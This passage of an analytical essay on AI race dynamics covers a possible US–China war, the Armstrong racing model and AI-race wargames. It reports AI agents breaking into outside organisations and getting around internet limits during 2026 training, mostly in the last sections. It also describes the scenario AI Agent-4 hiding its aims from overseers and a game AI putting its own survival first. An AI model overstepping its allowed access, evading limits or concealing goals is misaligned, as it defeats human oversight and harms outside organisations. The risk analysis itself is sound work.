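0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.34

If there were no chance of a crisis, the overall probability would be 0.30, so the crisis adds 0.04. In general, a crisis adds its own probability times the difference it makes to the probability of the outcome, here 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3).

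This is surprisingly little for a crisis that makes a handover two-thirds more likely. The crisis accounts for only 12 per cent of the handovers in this example, although a historian might well blame it for all of the 29 per cent or so that come with one. Most of those would have happened anyway. Preventing every crisis would lower the chance of a handover from 0.34 to 0.30, and so would reducing the peacetime chance from 0.30 to 0.25.

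The result depends heavily on that peacetime figure. If the chance of a handover without a crisis is only 0.05, the total is 0.14, and the possibility of a crisis accounts for 0.09 of that. The production web is relevant to the crisis stories even though it contains no crisis, because the more plausible a reader finds it, the less difference a crisis can make. If leaders respond to a crisis by taking authority back, the possibility of a crisis lowers the total. For example, if the chance of a handover is 0.2 in a crisis and 0.3 otherwise, the total falls from 0.30 to 0.28.

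A gap between the two figures can also appear when the crisis has no effect at all. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. If it advances fast, there is a 35 per cent chance of a crisis and a 60 per cent chance of a handover. If it advances slowly, the chances are 5 and 10 per cent. At either speed, a crisis doesn't change the chance of a handover. Yet when fast and slow worlds are counted together, handovers happen in about 54 per cent of the worlds with a crisis and 30 per cent of those without, almost the same gap as before. So a list of cases in which governments automated during a crisis would prove little without similar cases in which the technology was just as good but no crisis occurred.

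### Where conflict could act on the steps

A conflict could affect several steps at once, and small effects on each step would compound. Kempkey and colleagues propose three ways a conflict might raise the risk of losing control of AI. They wrote about civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a direct fight between great powers, but much of their reasoning doesn't depend on who is fighting.

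War may make people more likely to deploy misaligned systems, because testing takes time and the enemy may not wait. This argument assumes that safety requires some sacrifice of speed or performance, which may be false. War might also make commanders more cautious, because an unpredictable weapon is most dangerous to its owner during a battle.

People at war may also give AI systems riskier powers, such as access to secret communications or permission to issue orders without approval. This is most plausible in a fragile state fighting a long war, where AI replaces officials whom the government has lost or can no longer pay. It is much less plausible for the United States or China in a two-week standoff, because both would still have plenty of officials.

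Finally, war could make a misbehaving AI system harder to detect and stop. Outsiders may not be able to see what is happening in a conflict zone, tell whether an AI or a person caused it, or safely reach the machines to switch them off. Satellites and AI-assisted monitoring could help them see more. In a US–China crisis, the American government could at least enter its own data centres, but it would know far less about China's.

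Suppose, with invented numbers, that in peacetime a misaligned system has a 50 per cent chance of being put to use, a 50 per cent chance of then getting dangerous powers, and a 50 per cent chance of then going undetected until too late. The chance of all three is 12.5 per cent. If conflict raises each chance to 60 per cent, the combined chance rises to about 22 per cent. If conflict makes people more careful and lowers each to 40 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 6 per cent. A ten-point change at any one stage would be very hard to measure, so a modest mistake about how frightened people behave could lead to the conclusion that conflict lowers the risk when it actually raises it.

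Kempkey and colleagues call these three hypotheses the most speculative part of their paper, and they don't put numbers on them because they think the mechanisms are too speculative for even a rough calculation. They find little direct evidence, historical or otherwise, of how conflict affects the risk. They are also unsure whether conflict adds any pressure to deploy AI beyond what ordinary competition in AI would create. If it adds none at that stage or the others, the 0.5 and the 0.3 in the crisis example would be equal. The hypotheses also require the fighters to have very capable AI, which is less of an obstacle for the United States and China than for a militia.

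## How likely is a US–China confrontation over AI, and would a war speed AI up?

In AI 2027, Beijing commits to the AI race in mid-2026. The real Chinese government has given little public sign of doing so. The US government often talks about the race but hasn't always acted as if it were in one.

### Is either government racing?

American rhetoric easily meets the strict definition of racing, under which the main aim of AI policy is to reach AGI first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

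American policy is harder to interpret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper that collects many of these statements, points out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. It has let Nvidia ship the powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions. A government that wanted above all to reach AGI first would hardly let companies sell hardware to its only serious competitor. The Pentagon doesn't spend as if everything depended on AI, either. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI takes up roughly 1 per cent of the defence budget. He sees an "adoption competition", in which the armed force that learns to use AI best gains the advantage, even if the other side had it first.

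The paper finds no clear evidence that China is racing to superintelligence either, at least in what its government says and does in public. It quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied the rhetoric of the race, concluding that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, but others may be inflating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that stand to benefit from the policies a race would justify.

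Chinese officials would not mention a secret project in speeches. The chips and electricity it required would be difficult to hide, so the lack of public evidence is some evidence against one, but China has plenty of commercial data centres that could serve as cover.

Intelligence services can also report a threat that doesn't exist. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. Scharre told Rodriguez that the KGB judged its agents by how much they reported, so the agents fed the system bogus data. American analysts whose careers depended on finding a Chinese superintelligence project could make the same mistake. China might then start racing because Americans insist that it already is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this as the most important outcome to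 prevent.

Both governments have reason to worry about the gap between their countries' AI models. Lifland and colleagues estimate it at about seven months in 2026, although comparisons of released models leave out any that laboratories are holding back. If AI keeps improving at its present rate, a seven-month lead is a modest commercial advantage. But if the leading country automated its research and progressed five times as fast, as OpenBrain does in June 2027, it would make nearly three years of ordinary progress in those seven months.

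### How a race could start a war

Wars are expensive, so two governments that agree on who would win can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon explained in a 1995 article how rational governments may still go to war, and one of his reasons is that each may be too confident. In a simple version of the argument, no settlement satisfies both sides if

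*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 > *c*₁ + *c*₂

where each *p* is a government's own estimate of its chance of winning, and each *c* is the cost it expects, as a share of what the two are fighting over. Suppose each government gives itself a 65 per cent chance. Their estimates add up to 130 per cent, which is 30 points too many. If each expects a war to cost a tenth of what is at stake, the total cost is only 20 points and they may fight. If each expects it to cost half, they have every reason to settle.

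AI could make such disagreements larger. Governments can count each other's aircraft and tanks, but Scharre doubts that anyone could tell whose drone-swarm software was better except by fighting. Tests of AI ability are imprecise, and a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that the enemy had already broken into its networks. People also tend to trust automation too much, as several fatal accidents with Tesla's Autopilot showed. But Scharre thinks AI might also make surprise attacks harder by helping each side see what the other is doing. American intelligence predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and drones over the front line now make it hard for either army to gather troops unnoticed. He sees arguments for either effect being the stronger one.

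Fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead could cause a war even if both governments agreed about who was stronger. A country that gives itself a 40 per cent chance of winning today, but expects only a 5 per cent chance in two years, has a reason to fight now. The rival could promise not to exploit its future advantage, but it would have trouble making that promise believable. States have fought preventive wars for this reason.

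*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* nevertheless argues that fear of superintelligence is unlikely to lead to a confrontation soon. Most leaders would dismiss the danger as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be an extraordinary risk to take to stop computer research. This is consistent with the scenario in AI 2027, in which both governments consider using force but neither does. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and the paper argues that a government might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

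### Would a lead be decisive?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on how much a government should fear coming second. In the most reassuring essay, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any country take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed one. To do that safely, the attacker would need to either destroy all the other side's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving.

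Destroying them all means finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at the same moment. Suppose the attacker has to destroy 200 weapons and has a 99 per cent chance with each. Its chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Better AI might raise the chance for each weapon to 99.9 per cent, which would raise the chance of complete success to about 82 per cent. But nobody can rehearse such an operation, so the attacker couldn't be sure which figure was right, and it could lose several cities if it was wrong.

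The defender would respond too, perhaps by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, choosing routes at random, or smuggling bombs into the attacker's country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon also points to North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. Its small arsenal still makes an invasion very dangerous, and the United States' thousands of extra warheads have not stopped North Korea from building more.

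This is a strong argument against the hope of defence officials in AI 2027 that a six-month lead in AI could leave a nuclear power defenceless. The argument holds only if AI can't manipulate the people who guard the weapons, and Fearon admits that he has no answer if it can. He also takes no position on whether AI systems might pursue aims of their own.

Karl Mueller adds, in the editors' summary of his essay, that peace depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. A government might attack to prevent a disarming strike that its rival couldn't actually carry out. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will shoot first. He also doesn't rule out a war over Taiwan. He argues that nuclear weapons turn a great-power conflict from a contest of strength into a contest of risk-taking, which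 may be won by whichever side will accept more risk of nuclear war. China and the United States both care a great deal about Taiwan, and better AI targeting might help China disable nearby American forces at the start of an attack.

Espionage might make a rival's lead less frightening. In an essay in Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that the leading AI companies are far from ready to keep out skilled government hackers. But a country that can steal a rival's best model has less reason to bomb the data center where it runs. In AI 2027, China chooses to steal a US model and succeeds.

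Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could be safer. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when each was very unsure what the other could do and would tolerate. She expects a similarly uncertain period before AGI and would like it to be short. Once AGI existed, it could help governments work out how a blockade might escalate, for example, and how the other side would interpret it. If Beijing and Washington used similar simulations, they might at least agree on what was dangerous.

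Kreps assumes that governments will be able to follow one another's progress from published tests and the size of training runs, but racing gives each side a reason to hide its progress. She also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so speeding it up could remove decades of uncertainty. If AGI is only a few years away, there is much less uncertainty to remove, and governments have less time to learn what the new systems do. Brundage draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry, because he sees companies already cutting their safety testing from months to weeks or days. Kreps is probably right that secrecy is dangerous, but her remedy depends more on openness than on speed, and a race is much more likely to produce speed.

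### The odds for Taiwan

A war between China and the United States could easily begin for reasons unrelated to AI. China claims Taiwan, is building barges for landing troops, and reportedly wants its armed forces ready for a war over the island by 2027, the centenary of their founding. Being ready would make it easier for China to decide to attack, but wouldn't mean that it had decided to.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes odds from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with play money. Bettors put the chance of a Chinese invasion at 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030, which implies about a 10 per cent chance in each of 2028 and 2029 if China hasn't invaded by then. The post was written before mid-June 2026, since it gives Xi Jinping's age as 72, so the odds don't reflect that autumn's diplomacy. They probably exclude blockades,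 and bettors in other markets thought a more limited conflict was more likely. The post's author, who claims no expertise on China, considers the 22 per cent a little high and has bet on the question.

The main forecasts for advanced AI cover the same years. In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder was mid-2028, and Halstead gives a 60 per cent chance that it arrives by January 2030.

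If the two events are independent, Halstead's figure and Manifold's 37 per cent imply a 15 per cent chance of an invasion but no automated coder before 2030. They also imply a 22 per cent chance of both, and if either order is equally likely, the invasion comes first in half of those cases. The chance that China invades Taiwan before 2030 and before there is an automated coder is therefore roughly one in four. If Manifold's estimate is twice as high as it should be, that chance falls to about 13 per cent.

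The events are probably not fully independent, because rapid progress in AI would make Taiwan's chip factories more valuable and an American lead more alarming to China. But even the lower figure is too high to ignore. The AI Futures Project leaves this risk out of its forecasts because it assumes the fastest feasible progress, which excludes a war that cuts off the supply of chips.

### What a war would do to AI

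A war over Taiwan would probably slow AI development, at least at first. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, most of them at the company TSMC, and either side might well destroy TSMC's factories. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites an estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a far gloomier one that the world's production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Both estimates imply a serious delay, but how long it would last is uncertain.

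AI progress would not stop, because companies would still have the chips they already owned. AI 2027 assumes that algorithms and computing power each contribute half of ordinary progress. On that assumption, if a war stopped the growth in computing power for 20 months while wartime funding made algorithms improve 50 per cent faster, AI would make 15 months' worth of ordinary progress in that time. Algorithms would have to improve twice as fast as usual to make up for the lost growth in computing power, and researchers need computing power to test them.

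Governments facing a crisis can raise money quickly, but money doesn't help much if nobody is making chips. They could get a one-time boost by moving existing chips from consumer products to research, or by merging several companies' supplies, as the President does in AI 2027's slowdown ending. This would help most if AI could already do the research itself, because the existing chips might then be enough to reach superintelligence. So a war in 2027 would probably delay advanced AI by a year or more, but a war in the mid-2030s might come too late to delay it much.

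The war could also damage much more than chip factories. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* expects that ending trade between the two countries would cause an economic crisis that holds back AI in both. Attacks on power grids or large-scale cyberwar would delay AI further, even if neither side used nuclear weapons against cities. This is speculation, but AI companies need reliable electricity and customers who can pay.

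It is less clear which country would be set back more. The United States would still have TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could make, and it would almost certainly stop selling chips to China. China's own factories are less advanced but would be difficult to shut down without bombing them. Another commenter on the same post worries that losing Taiwan would leave the two countries with about the same computing power, and that neither could then risk slowing down to fix a misaligned system. That would rule out AI 2027's slowdown ending, which depends on a large American advantage in computing power.

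A blockade or a siege of Taiwan's outlying islands could have the opposite effect on supply if it ended in a deal. The United States might loosen its export controls, or let China use TSMC's technology, in return for peace. American leaders who still thought of AI as an ordinary industry might see this as a minor concession. China would then get more computing power without capturing a working factory.

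Leaders might also begin to take AGI seriously during the fighting. In that case, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts secret government projects, assassinations, and attacks on data centres and chip factories, with little room for safety research. AI would arrive later than in peacetime, but less responsible people would control it, and a delay of 20 months would help only if somebody used it to make AI safer. A war therefore slows the capability step in the handover stories and could make the decision to press on more likely.

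### Three summits and a hotline

The two governments spent much of 2026 trying to avoid such a war. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen on 19 November, and were due to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times). They also extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027.

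Unofficial talks came first. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe their trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April to discuss how people could lose control of advanced AI. Kelly brought a method for spotting early warnings, adapted from intelligence work. They came home convinced there was a basis for structured dialogue, although as advocates of engagement they were perhaps likely to reach that conclusion anyway.

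In September the governments announced a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly. The American text calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term "AI", while the Chinese text calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

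It is unclear whether that exchange took place. In a speech reported on 11 November by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue, but he spoke of the main business as still to come. The two countries expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. Sharing safety methods is in each country's interest, since neither would benefit if the other lost control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

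AI came up again when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, says Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control at all times. He also urged the Americans to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

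That is broader than the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weak requirement, because an officer with twenty seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation would meet it.

Compliance would be hard to check even if the wording were stronger. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They instead propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable, for example with separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies might cooperate to keep lucrative government contracts, but an army that wanted to hide its automation would have a strong reason to refuse.

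The talks between the armed forces are less ambitious and may do more good in a crisis. A new working group on crisis communication met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the South China Morning Post. In August the American commander in the Pacific met his Chinese counterpart responsible for the area around Taiwan, in the first such face-to-face talks for two years. The officers in *Artificial Escalation* look for reliable contact of this kind and can't find it. But China may cut off contact when tension rises over Taiwan, which is when the two countries would need it most. It suspended a hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and did not agree to restore it until November 2023.

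## Does fear of losing the race override warnings about the AI?

In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite the safety team's warning, with a Chinese competitor close behind. Better evidence from the safety team might persuade a member who doubts the danger, whatever China is doing, but it wouldn't change the vote of a member who already believes in the danger and is more afraid of China.

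### A race in which everyone knows the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) describes a mathematical model in which several teams, all of which believe in the danger, race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

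A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *h*, where *h* is its hostility towards the winner ("enmity" in the paper). A team doesn't mind who wins if *h* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *h* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. The rival's AI would then work with about that probability, so overtaking is worth *s* − *d* to it. If the rival stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *h*) to the rival. Overtaking is therefore the better choice if

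*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *h*)

which is the same as *s* > *d*/*h*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving its rival a reason to overtake, so it chooses

*s* = *d*/*h*

or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the hostility.

With a lead of 0.2 and a hostility of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, its rival would expect a payoff of 0.3 from staying behind and almost 0.4 from overtaking. The leader would have to cut its safety in response, the rival would cut again, and they would stop only when the leader reached 0.4. If hostility rises to 1, the rival would give up every precaution to win, so the leader's safety falls to 0.2, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

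In the model, both teams already know how dangerous the race is and would prefer a safer one, so more evidence of the danger wouldn't help them.

When all teams know each other's capability, adding more teams raises the risk of disaster because the top two are usually closer in capability. If hostility is 1 and capability varies over the same range as safety, the model gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

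In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about capabilities can also make disaster more likely. With two teams, a hostility of 1, and capability varying over a range twice as wide as safety, there is no chance of disaster if neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. The chance is 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, when it may otherwise have assumed it had room to be careful. This counts against Sarah Kreps's hope that governments will be safer if they can follow each other's progress. She has a better case when rivals are less hostile. At a hostility of 0.5, with capability varying over only half the range of safety, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if each team knows both capabilities and 78 per cent if each knows only its own.

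### A larger lead should buy more caution

With hostility at 1, a two-month lead allows roughly two months of safety work. If OpenBrain needed a year to build a trustworthy replacement for Agent-4, it would have to slow China down, find more computing power or make the two governments less hostile.

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 fits the model fairly well, since extra computing power lets OpenBrain recover from using a slower, safer system. The race ending fits less well, because OpenBrain's leaders become bolder after the vote even though their lead grows by a month, which in the model would let them take more precautions.

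Rivalry alone therefore can't explain AI 2027's "race" ending. The leaders must also underestimate the danger or want something else, such as keeping their own power. The scenario describes them as too easily convinced that Agent-4 is now safe. After the safety team's memo leaks, China joins the European, Indian, Israeli and Russian governments in calling for a pause. A committee that believed the memo would have had good reason to find out whether China was serious.

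Armstrong and colleagues mention several ways to refine the model, such as levels of hostility that vary between teams, uncertain information about capability, and gradual adjustment instead of a jump to the final result. They also leave out hostility above 1, which would describe a team that preferred a disaster to its rival's success. Few leaders would prefer a disaster that killed them too, though some might claim they would.

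Readers have suggested other changes. In comments collected on the LessWrong page *ai arms race*, one reader argues that developers may need some safety for their AI to work in the real world at all, and proposes adding a government regulator. If an AI that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, even a company in a hurry has a reason to fix it. That reason is weaker for an AI like Agent-4, which does excellent work and hides what it wants.

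The model also has no treaties or sabotage. Each team chooses its level of safety once and learns nothing during the race, whereas the committee's members get a worrying report halfway through and have to decide whether to believe it.

### Forty-three games

People who act out an AI race can learn, negotiate and cheat. In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. The teams choose their actions without knowing what the others are doing, and may keep some actions secret. They also decide how to split their research between making AI more capable and making it safe. The game builds up to the deployment of AI that would change life as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll determines whether that AI is safe.

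Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play. In almost every game, the person running it explicitly offered the team about to deploy the chance to wait, but no team ever delayed because of immediate safety concerns.

Many of these players were already worried about AI. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. Teams playing companies often lectured both governments about safety while neglecting it in their own research. Near the end of the game, they hurried to do the missing safety work or tried to get a government to pay for it.

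If forty such teams had faced this choice independently and none had waited, we could be fairly confident that fewer than about 7 per cent of similar teams would wait. That would be strong evidence about how players of Intelligence Rising behave, but much weaker evidence about how presidents or chief executives would.

Some players did pause development earlier, before reaching human-level AI, and often avoided a catastrophe by doing so, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this may be less realistic. In almost every game, somebody also became an advocate for safety, in some cases perhaps only to gain influence. So warnings could change what players did while the end of the race was still some way off. AI 2027's committee votes only about two months before superintelligence arrives, much closer to the point when nobody in the games would wait.

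The game's rules probably contribute to this. Several teams often completed their AI on the last turn, when a team that waited could lose its only chance to win. A real company could still release its AI the following year. But an executive who expected a rival's superintelligence to settle everything might also feel that waiting would lose the company its only chance.

The games also show why it may not be enough for the leading country to be careful. In quite a few of them, the side that was behind attacked the leader to prevent deployment, using cyberattacks, armed force and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. Sometimes the rival attacked even though the leader had worked hard to make its AI safe, because it expected even a safe superintelligence to impose the leading country's values forever. The racing model doesn't include such attacks, since a team that is behind can only go faster.

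Only a few games produced a deal to slow down or build the AI together, and these deals were fragile. The person running the game could ask each team in secret whether it was keeping the agreement, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity was breaking it. For example, a company might sign a treaty against risky research but continue that research in private. American elections also disrupted agreements, usually when a Republican president replaced a Democrat, though players disagreed widely about how such a president would behave.

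After four years of running the games, the three organizers were much more worried that an AI race could lead to war. They live in Britain and the United States and say they are strongly committed to Western values, but they had also become more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially with an agreement that protected Western states' autonomy. In the racing model's terms, their hostility had fallen. They came to this view by watching dozens of simulated races end badly, an experience no government has had.

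Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) overstated the evidence from Intelligence Rising when it reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. The people who ran the games also helped design them and wrote up the results. They made AI progress faster than they expected, partly to make players think, and set the rules so that companies would get ahead of governments that didn't act early. They had written reports on only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory.

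The players' backgrounds also limit the results. In the games, the Chinese government usually took safety at least as seriously as the American government did, and more seriously than the companies did. About half the games took place in Britain and none in China. Most players came from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles. The finding about the Chinese government may be true, but it mainly shows how Westerners who think about AI imagine that government would act.

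### When the leader wants to stop

The AI 2027 team runs exercises in which AI advances as fast as in the scenario, but players can choose a different ending. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes one with about a dozen people. Two played the American President and his chief of staff, and one represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each half-hour round stood for a few months.

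The AI researcher Steven Adler played the AI and rolled dice to find out what it wanted. The rolls produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if it had to choose. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably have planned better than he did, which makes the game easier for the human side than reality might be. Using dice is sensible because it stops players from assuming that the AI must be hostile. A player who wants to continue can honestly hope for a good roll, much as the committee's majority hopes that the safety team is wrong.

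Another participant has described two of these exercises with opposite results. In one, the American government was far more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and people won easily. In the other, China had the worried and competent government, which considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other players acted roughly as the organisers expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

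The difference comes from bargaining power. The United States can probably win the race without a deal, at some risk of losing control of its AI, so China gains from almost any agreement that gives it a share of the future. But a Chinese government that proposes a pause has little to offer an American government that expects to win and isn't afraid of its own AI. In the second game, China couldn't even win over trading partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose Washington. China also had little time, because the game began about nine months before superintelligence, though one person involved thought China could have played more boldly.

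The American companies' tests in that game also failed to reveal that the AI was misaligned. The companies tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, and this AI wanted power but had some ethical limits. So the companies produced no clear warning that fear of losing would have had to override.

The organisers decided in advance how worried each government would be, so these games can't show whether a real president would listen to a warning. They do suggest that it matters a great deal which of the two presidents listens. This is tentative, because there were only two games and the players made different choices in each, but it is consistent with AI 2027's race ending, in which Beijing wants a pause and Washington refuses.

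Role-play is good for finding moves that a model leaves out, such as the attack by the losing side, but poor for measuring how often people would make them. Players decide in minutes what a government would argue about for weeks, and they face no real consequences, so they may take risks that they would never take if real lives were at stake. But real leaders might be less cautious than the players, most of whom had already heard the arguments about AI risk.

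### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, real companies had to decide whether to stop training. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

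At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The company stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

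On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

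OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

OpenAI paused more than once without a government order. Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that the leading American company was only zero to two months ahead of the others, so OpenAI could easily have lost its place by pausing. Its pauses contradict the simplest version of the race argument, in which a company with a close competitor cannot risk stopping.

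But the warnings were much clearer than the circumstantial evidence against Agent-4. The July 2026 incident had a victim outside the company, and reports on it were soon published. Executives who knew that customers, journalists and politicians were watching had good reasons to stop even if they weren't especially afraid of misaligned AI. OpenBrain has no such incident to respond to, because Agent-4 does nothing dramatic before the vote.

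The GPT-6.1 decision is a closer comparison, since the reported evidence came from the company's own tests. But in a race to automate research, a company can withhold a model from its customers and still get most of the advantage by using it internally. OpenBrain keeps its most dangerous models from the public and uses them to do research. OpenAI's September pause was more demanding than cancelling a release, because it also restricted what the company's most capable models could do internally.

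What happened after OpenAI's first pause is less reassuring. The company lifted the hold on its largest run on 28 August, and the agent got around its internet limits 23 days later. The failures may have had different causes, and stricter monitoring may have caught something the company would have missed in the spring. But OpenBrain also makes some changes and carries on in the story, so a short pause fits the story if the repairs don't work.

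### Promises and brakes

In February, before any of these incidents, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The leader behaves very similarly in the racing model, where safety depends on the size of the lead.

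Anthropic was more cautious that summer than the new policy required of a company without a lead. But it stopped only some of its work, and a company can pause risky tests for a few weeks without falling far behind. Anthropic had ruled out promising to stop completely, possibly until somebody solved a difficult problem, while its competitors continued.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September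 2026).

Evaluators take up relatively little of a company's time, so it can accept them even if its competitors don't. A company that slows down loses ground unless its competitors slow down too, which is why Amodei wanted the industry to coordinate it. The companies' choices so far are what we would expect from the racing model. Good evaluators could still influence the committee member who doubts the danger. If they had worked inside OpenBrain, the committee might have heard about Agent-4 from someone with no stake in the company's success.

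On 26 September, a day after the US government announced its AI dialogue with China, Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel...* (September 2026). Three days later he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

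Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) describes an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company can ignore an auditor who tells it to stop. OpenBrain's Oversight Committee has more power, since it can end all internal use of a model, but in the race ending it still decides to continue using it.

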